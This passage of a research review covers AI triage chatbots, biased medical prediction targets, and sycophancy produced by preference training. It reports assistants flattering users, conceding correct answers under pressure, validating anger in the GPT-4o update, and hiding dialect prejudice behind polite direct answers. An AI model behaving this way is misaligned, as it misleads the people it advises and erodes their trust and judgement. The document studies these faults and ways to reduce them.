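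### Chatbots that advise people at home

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public health advice, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days of the launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, including by the patient's race and sex. For each case, the system had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department at once.

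For cases with a single right answer, the system was correct about 66% of the time. It under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that needed only care at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that extreme cases may be rare in the training data. Like the nurses in the KATE study, the system tended to choose middle levels of urgency, but this doesn't show that it learned the tendency from triage nurses.

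The widely reported 51.6% figure comes from only four case descriptions of either a worsening asthma attack or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the system made no under-triage errors in 128 answers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British medical magazine, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

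The system did share at least one weakness with people. When two levels were acceptable, its advice differed from the usual answer 3.3% of the time. This rose to 13.3% when the description included a remark such as a friend saying the problem was nothing serious, though almost all the changed answers were still acceptable. The system also had a fault that a nurse is unlikely to have. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it displayed a crisis line in all 16 answers when given only the symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results.

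Under-triage rates were 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more, so they don't rule out a racial gap.

### How the answer format changes the error rate

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 descriptions, without the variations, to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed whether the message used the study's clinical wording or sounded like a patient, and whether the model had to pick a letter or could answer in its own words.

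| Message and answer | Acceptable advice, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Clinical wording, own words | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, own words | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, while under-triage tripled. Four emergencies among 60 cases have little effect on overall accuracy, so the two figures should be reported in separate columns.

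The worst figure is also less alarming than it looks. In the test that used the patient's wording, every answer counted as under-triage was classed as "within 24 to 48 hours", but most of these answers advised seeing someone the same day. For the diabetic patient, the typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones now, and to go to an emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as the judges that converted these answers to letters, with instructions to ignore such conditions. Forcing a letter had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, where three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of answers when they had to pick a letter, and in all 25 answers when they used their own words.

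A doctor who checked a sample of answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. If experts disagree about the right level of care, some of the measured error comes from the answer key. The diabetes result is easier to interpret. When asked to choose a lettered option, all six models chose the emergency department for that patient every time.

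Later tests report under-triage separately more often. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gave results for 150 answers per model to questions about breathing problems, 50 of them high-risk:

| Model | Acceptable advice, all cases | Under-triage, all cases | Under-triage, high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 4.7% | 8% |
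| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 13.3% | 22% |

Every model under-triaged high-risk patients more often than its overall under-triage rate suggests. But a low under-triage rate isn't enough by itself, because a system could achieve 0% by sending everyone to hospital. That rule would have been 50% accurate in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where half the cases needed immediate emergency care and six models averaged 89.11% accuracy.

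In the ChatGPT Health study and its replication, doctors set or checked the answers, but no humans took the test for comparison. The respiratory study likewise compared the models only with one another and with reference answers. The models' error rates are not directly comparable with the third of critically ill patients whom Californian nurses ranked too low, because those nurses were judging real people in busy departments, on a different scale.

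Nurses may also be the wrong comparison for a chatbot that people use at home. Without it, many users would decide for themselves, ask a relative or search the web. The relevant comparison is how often those people stay at home when they need emergency care, with and without the chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a trial in which members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied advice even when it was correct. A test that gives the model a complete description and grades only its reply misses both kinds of error.

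## Two medical algorithms and the choice of what to predict

Training a triage model on later outcomes instead of nurses' decisions helps only if the outcomes reflect how ill patients were. Two American studies outside the emergency department show how much the choice of target matters. One examined a score that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. The other trained a neural network to predict patients' own reports of pain from knee X-rays, instead of the radiologists' grades that developers normally use.

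### A score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside auditors, they also knew the algorithm's inputs and what its developer had trained it to predict.

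The algorithm ranked patients using their insurance claims from the previous year and did not use their race. The hospital automatically identified the top 3% for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The aim was to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

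Sick people generally cost more to treat than healthy people, so the target looked reasonable. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including transport, time off work, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

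An invented example shows what this does to the ranking. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients, and admits anyone with predicted costs of $8,000:

illnesses needed to qualify = $8,000 ÷ spending per illness

Black patients generally had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. At the score that led to automatic selection, white patients had an average of 3.8 chronic illnesses and Black patients had 4.8, or 26% more. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. Leaving out race did not prevent this, because the claims included past costs, and people who cost little one year often cost little the next.

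The score looked fair when evaluated against actual costs. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that the disparity appeared only when researchers used more direct measures of need.

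### Retraining the score on illness

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a score without the bias. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have. A real score has to predict them, so it could not be expected to match that result.

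The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and left out race. They differed only in what they were trained to predict.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
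| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to illnesses nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter to an insurer that mainly wanted to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, so illness is probably the better target even for the programme's purposes.

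The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the patients, inputs and training process but changed the target to a combination of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of the remaining excess may be because the target still included cost.

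Optum, which sells the score, called the study's conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It said that the cost model was only one factor in selecting patients, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The study's data give this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

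The doctors had seen the scores, though, and the study didn't include any doctors who chose patients without them, so it can't show whether the scores were more biased than the human judgement they supplemented.

### A network trained on knee pain

Osteoarthritis wears down the joints and often causes pain. Radiologists usually rate its severity in the knee with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4 and depends on signs such as a narrowed joint space and bony growths. They apply it inconsistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, studies have found agreement of 0.56 to 0.80 between different readers and as low as 0.26 between repeated gradings by the same reader, according to *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (2026).

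Developers have responded by training networks to assign the grade. *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction*, a 2025 review, lists the goals as standardising the readings, reducing variation between readers and saving time. By the logic of Goldberg's formulas, such a network should remove much of the inconsistency but still miss whatever the readers all miss, because it is trained to predict the grade.

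In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues looked for a blind spot of this kind. Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers had therefore tended to attribute the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Pierson and colleagues considered whether the grade misses physical damage inside the knee.

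The researchers used X-rays of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. These people had also answered questions about pain in each knee, which gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 of the people and tested it on the other 1,295. They trained it mainly to predict the pain score, but also to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features, to try to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image.

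In the test group, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers then compared patients whose knees looked equally damaged:

share of the gap accounted for = 1 − (gap between equally damaged knees ÷ 10.6)

Comparing people with the same damage according to radiologists' grades still left a gap of 9.7 points. Using the network's scores instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points. The network's scores also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the radiologists' grades did.

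| Gap in pain | Accounted for by the radiologists' grade | Accounted for by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

More than half of the racial gap remained, and the causes of the remainder may lie outside the knee or not show on an X-ray. The network also predicted any one person's pain poorly. It accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between observations, compared with 10% for the grade.

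Kellgren and Lawrence published the grade in 1957, and it was developed on white British patients, so it may miss damage that matters more in other groups. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* (2026) notes that it also combines several kinds of damage into one number. The grade has only five levels, but that was not the main problem. When Pierson and colleagues sorted the network's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the grades, the scores predicted pain almost as well as before, but they matched the radiologists' grade only 49% of the time. The grade and the other 18 features together accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's scores. The rest presumably includes something that radiologists don't record, but the researchers could not identify it.

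The difference could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. In a simulation that kept the total number of severe knees the same, using the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%.

### Did the network recognise damage or race?

Networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans, as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) notes. A network that recognised race from knee X-rays could shrink the gap by predicting more pain for every Black patient, without detecting any damage. Pierson and colleagues found that their network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial group, so it must have learned something besides race, though it could also have learned race.

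Stronger evidence comes from a network the researchers trained with no Black patients in its data. It had no examples from which to learn that Black patients report more pain, yet it accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or roughly 20%. Networks trained on the same amount of data with Black patients included accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade, or a little over 40%. The increase could come from learning to detect kinds of damage that are more common or more painful in Black patients, or from recognising race.

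Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used the same collection of X-rays to show how easily networks exploit misleading patterns, which might include differences between clinics or machines. Their networks could "predict" from a knee X-ray whether someone avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health, where the study was led. Pierson and colleagues had checked for this problem by training their network on data from four recruitment sites and testing it on the fifth, repeating the process so that each site was tested once. The network then accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap, and the grade for 7%. The lower figure for the network is probably a better guide to how it would perform at a new hospital.

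### Whether the faults were inherited

The evidence that a system inherited its fault from people is more complete for the spending score than for knee grading.

| Condition | Spending score | Knee grading |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is in the human data | Yes. Black patients cost $1,801 less at the same number of illnesses | Probably. The grade misses visible signs related to pain |
| The trained system has the fault | Yes. Black patients had 26% more illnesses at the cut-off | Likely, but not measured |
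| The fault changes with the target | Yes. The Black share of the top 3% rose from 14.1% to 26.7% | Partly. The share of the gap accounted for rose from 9% to 43%, but the 9% is for radiologists |

The fault in the spending data comes as much from the health system as from anyone's judgement. Even if a doctor treats every patient who comes in equally well, the data will be biased if some patients can't get to the clinic.

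Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' knee grades, and it reproduced them closely. It probably reproduced the radiologists' blind spot too, but the study reported only the network's accuracy, not how much of the pain gap its grades accounted for. Its grades might account for somewhat more of the gap than the radiologists' did, because a consistent copy would remove their random errors. Comparing this network with the one trained on pain would separate the effect of predicting pain from the effect of grading consistently.

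### Errors in the better targets

Recorded illness is a better measure of need than spending, but it has some of the same bias, because a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis caused by poor care and barriers to access among the sources of bias in medical data. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) adds that clinicians' judgement influences which diagnoses they record. Suppose doctors record 90% of one group's illnesses and 80% of another's. On average, someone in the first group with 5 illnesses would have 4.5 on record, and someone in the second group would need about 5.6 illnesses to have the same number on record. Retraining on recorded illness would leave this part of the bias in place, and testing against recorded illness would not detect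 it.

Reported pain has different errors, because people use pain scales differently and the same person may answer differently after a bad night. The network averages out random variation, but if groups consistently describe the same pain differently, it could learn that difference to the extent that it can distinguish the groups. It did detect more than passing complaints. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose network scores were worse by one standard deviation had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

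Sometimes nobody has recorded the outcome an algorithm should predict. A care-management programme should ideally choose the patients who would benefit most from it, but each patient either joins or doesn't, so nobody can record the difference it makes to that patient. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems get around this by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. Testing that assumption would require an experiment, or at least a careful comparison of similar patients inside and outside the programme.

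Other targets take years to observe. *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs* reports that, in the knee dataset Pierson and colleagues used, 40% of patients who had one knee replaced had the other replaced within eight years. A developer who wants to predict the second replacement has to wait for those outcomes, and by then surgeons may have changed whom they operate on. Whether a patient has surgery also depends on human decisions. Black patients in Pierson's data had 22% lower odds of knee surgery, so a model trained to predict surgery could rate their need for it as lower.

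A target can also look easier to predict than it is when the outcome is observed only in selected patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that use heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies that includes heart attacks. It describes how this selection can make part of the target seem predictable within the selected group, even though the tracing contains little information about it.

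### What has happened since

Within days of the 2019 study, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, the company behind the score, to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Government Technology. The consultancy Milliman (2020) later tested two of its own risk models, which rely on diagnoses, and found no sign of racial bias by Obermeyer's definition. Milliman had an obvious interest in that result, but its test at least compared the health of patients with the same score.

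In his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He proposed that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state openly what the algorithms predict.

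Researchers have since developed ways to catch a bad target earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the spending case using a measure based on how easily a model learns each group's labels. With data on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, the measure identified which target produced the least bias. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model predicts what it is supposed to, since a model can pass the usual fairness tests while predicting something else.

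If no better target exists, developers can still choose the inputs more carefully. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines that choice for the spending score. Living close to a hospital, for example, might raise a patient's spending without making them sicker, so including it could improve predictions of cost but worsen the selection of patients. Developers can also separate the prediction from the decision. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) argues that an accurate forecast of spending may be useful to an insurer but still be the wrong basis for deciding who gets extra care.

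Knee grading has mostly become more consistent. According to *Deep Learning Analysis of Routine Preoperative Knee Radiographs*, software increasingly assigns the Kellgren–Lawrence grade instead of a radiologist.

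## Chat assistants trained on people's preferences

A chat assistant seems to have no reason to take your side when you ask for advice, as a friend may do out of loyalty. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in its experiments often described assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the assistants only echoed participants' own views. AI researchers use the term sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear, a human fault that an impartial adviser should lack.

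Developers usually train an assistant first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce the answers that raters prefer. A triage model that copies nurses can pick up the faults of the people doing the job. An assistant trained on preferences can also pick up the faults of the people it serves, who may like agreement more than correction.

### How choices become rewards

In a common form of preference training, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to give each answer a score that explains those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

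chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

When two answers have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that raters will pick each one 50% of the time. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one agrees more with the user, and raters pick that one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

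The developer next adjusts the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for departing from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution to this trade-off. For two kinds of answer, it comes to:

new odds of an agreeable answer = old odds × e^(reward gap ÷ penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by about 58. A model that used to give agreeable answers half the time now gives them about 98% of the time. The table shows the results for other preferences and weights, each starting from an even split.

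| Raters pick the agreeable answer | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.5 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |

The assistant matches the raters' preference at a weight of 1 and exaggerates it at lower weights, much as the copy of the hiring judge did. Raising the weight would limit the exaggeration, but also anything useful the assistant could learn from the raters.

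The same arithmetic can reduce flattery. If raters prefer an accurate correction to an agreeable error 60% of the time, the share of agreeable errors falls from 50% to 2%. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor flattery, using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers repeatedly generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, flattery became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

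The formula assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so real training will usually move a model less than the table suggests.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence that raters reward flattery. They found flattery in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more favourable feedback on a piece of writing if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when the user questioned its correct answers. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the study also examined the raters' choices.

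Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used these comparisons to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. But by the ideal formula, even a preference as small as 56%, with a weight of 0.1, would turn an even split between two answers into 92% for the preferred one.

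Some raters reward flattery because they don't know the right answer. In another experiment, crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up chose between a persuasive defence of a user's misconception and an explanation of why it was wrong. They usually chose the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive defence above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored it higher, but it still favoured the defence 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

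*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. The researchers, most of them at Meta, graded how far answers in three collections of preference data agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The middle column of the table leaves out pairs in which both answers agreed with the user equally. The last column covers moral or personal claims that the researchers' grader judged wrong, and gives how often raters chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one.

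| Collection and raters | Chose the more agreeable answer | Lean towards agreement on wrong moral claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers imagining they had asked the question | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena: users judging answers to their own questions | 59% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 52% | −2.3 points |

The 59% figures are close to the 60% in the worked example, but they include many cases in which the user was right, and the preference for agreement was often strongest in those cases. A model trained on such data could still learn that agreement is rewarded without learning when it is. The differences in the last column also suggest that a taste for flattery isn't a fixed human trait, since it varies with who is rating and what they rate.

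### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

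The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Most of the tests before release had gone well. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' reaction. User approval was part of both the training target and the test, which made the test unlikely to detect excessive flattery. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when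 user tests look good.

Flattery increased when OpenAI changed the rewards and decreased when it restored the old model, which roughly meets the third condition for an inherited fault. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Because of these other changes, and because OpenAI's account gives no measurements of flattery before and after the update, we can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up data contributed.

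### Flattery before preference training

If preference training were the main source of flattery, models should flatter much less before it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. In one test, users described their beliefs and asked the model to take a side on a question about politics, philosophy or language technology. A model that didn't favour the user's side would agree with the user 50% of the time.

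| Version of the model | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | 71.4% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| After imitating example answers | 91.8% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| After preference training | 91.8% | 81.8% | 92.0% |
| Final version | 91.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

In two other tests, the researchers checked whether models abandon correct answers under pressure and whether they flatter people who ask for personal advice. Across the nine combinations of test and model, preference training increased flattery in only four, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than raters' preferences.

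This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause of flattery, but it doesn't rule out the raters' influence. Other companies' chat models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote many of the example answers. A model trained on those examples could have learned flattery that raters had rewarded in an earlier model. In all three models, the answers raters chose also produced more of the internal activity associated with flattery than the answers they rejected.

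### Effects on people who ask for advice

Cheng and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions or plans 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Strangers on Reddit may well be blunter than friends, so these figures don't show that assistants are more flattering than the people users would otherwise have asked.

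In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either supported or criticised what they had done. Those with the supportive assistant rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their assistant more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who trained on ratings like these would reward the assistant that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

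The experiment didn't include people who received no advice, so part of the difference may come from the critical assistant changing people's minds. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned. Some then decided alone, and the others talked to an ordinary assistant or to one instructed to flatter more.

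The ordinary assistant gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the assistant to push people further apart. The more flattering assistant brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no assistant did. Users probably discounted some of the flattery and learned from the rest of the answer. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant made people's decisions more accurate.

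These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Someone choosing an investment has less pride at stake than someone who has fallen out with a sister, and may accept a counterargument more easily. Advice can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot's default replies had this effect on people trying to discover a rule, who became more confident but got no closer to the correct rule.

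Users don't always prefer a more flattering assistant. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the ordinary GPT-5.4 mini with three versions given special instructions, two that flattered users and one that put accuracy first. About 400 people each used one of the four to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary model, but found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

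That version was also much harder to talk out of a correct answer. In a separate test, when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the most flattering one. A developer who relied on ratings from users like these would have little reason to add flattery to an ordinary assistant, but would also be discouraged from removing the flattery it already has.

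### A stronger bias towards inaction

Chat training can also strengthen omission bias, a human bias that has little to do with pleasing the user. People often judge harm they cause by acting as worse than the same harm they allow to happen. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave moral dilemmas to chat models and to people, and found a stronger omission bias in the models. They repeated the comparison with two more groups of nearly 500 people each, using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit for the last group.

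Most of the models also tended to answer "no", a bias the people didn't have. Suppose someone has seen a colleague falsify expenses. A model with this bias may answer "no" when asked "Should I report it?" and "no" again when asked "Should I keep quiet?" The user gets opposite advice depending on how they phrase the question, and probably never finds out.

Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing models with and without fine-tuning. According to PsyPost, the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version trained only to predict text did not. Neither did Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. So the biases probably came from training the model to be a chatbot, not from human text or human choices alone.

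Itzhak and colleagues swapped fine-tuning data between two models and concluded that most cognitive biases originate before fine-tuning. Both findings can be true. If every kind of chat training makes a model less likely to recommend action, swapping one set of chat data for another would not reveal the effect.

The omission bias only partly meets the conditions for an inherited fault. People and the models both have it, and it changes with training, but nobody has shown that it came from the people who wrote or rated the training answers. It could instead come from developers' efforts to keep chatbots from encouraging harm, which can teach a model that advising against action is safe. Comparing models with different training also doesn't separate the effect of imitating example answers from that of preference training, since a chat model has usually had both.

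### Prejudice that raters cannot see

Preference training works better against faults that a rater can see in a single answer. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied a fault that is harder to see, the dialect prejudice mentioned earlier, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. Models judge speakers of African American English more harshly than speakers of Standard American English, but answer favourably when asked directly about African Americans.

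Training on human preferences improved what the models said openly about African Americans, but it didn't remove their prejudice about dialect. This widened the gap between the two, so a model could seem unprejudiced to anyone who only asked it about race.

The way raters work plausibly explains this. They compare two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between those answers. A rater can reject an openly racist answer, but a suggestion that the writer of a message might be a cleaner looks wrong only if the model suggests a professor when the same message is written in the other dialect. No rater has been asked to compare answers across the two prompts. Developers could look for this prejudice by giving a model matched pairs of prompts, as researchers do with names on résumés, and then penalise differences between the answers.

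More polite answers to direct questions are therefore poor evidence that a model has lost a prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Better raters

Raters who know more should reward fewer wrong answers that agree with the user. To estimate how much a perfect rater could achieve, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to defend misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers for each one, and kept the answer that a preference model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the answers selected by Claude 2's preference model were still flattering about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%. Even this judge could not eliminate the flattery, because it could only choose among the answers the model produced.

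It may also help to have someone other than the user rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share the mistake in the prompt. The preference data fit this idea. Chatbot Arena's users rated replies to their own questions, and they favoured agreement with wrong moral claims more than raters in the other two collections did. However, the three collections also contain different questions and answers, so the raters may not be the reason. Even ideal raters would not remove the flattery that models learn before preference training.

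### Written principles

A developer can write rules for good answers and have another model grade answers by them, which avoids some of the raters' weaknesses. Even a short instruction has some effect. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the text that Claude 2's preference model was scoring, the model selected fewer flattering answers, though still many more than the ideal judge did.

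Training a model on principles can also reintroduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading rules, then trained a small Llama model on the resulting grades. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the rules emphasised these values than when they played them down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to cause the problem, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Developers who write rules rewarding kindness should therefore also specify what the model should do when the user is wrong.

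A written principle doesn't change a model's behavior unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Rewards for checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the human rater with a program that checks the answer. This removes the influence of the rater's preference for being told they are right. If a user insists on a wrong sum and the model agrees, the program can withhold the reward.

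Training with checkable rewards works only on the questions the checker covers, and no program can check whether someone owes their sister an apology. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 percentage points during its final stage of training, which used checkable rewards. This was far more than the rise during preference training. Tülu 3's agreement rose by only 1.5 points during a similar stage. Yang and colleagues don't establish why OLMo 3 changed so much, but a reward for correct sums doesn't penalise a model for adopting a user's politics, so nothing in the reward would have stopped the increase.

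### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the rewards as they are but subtracting a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − penalty × agreement with a false belief

If the agreeable answer in the worked example endorsed a false belief, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the reward gap, and the model would stay at an even split instead of moving to 98%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty prevents preference training from increasing flattery while changing the rest of the result as little as possible.

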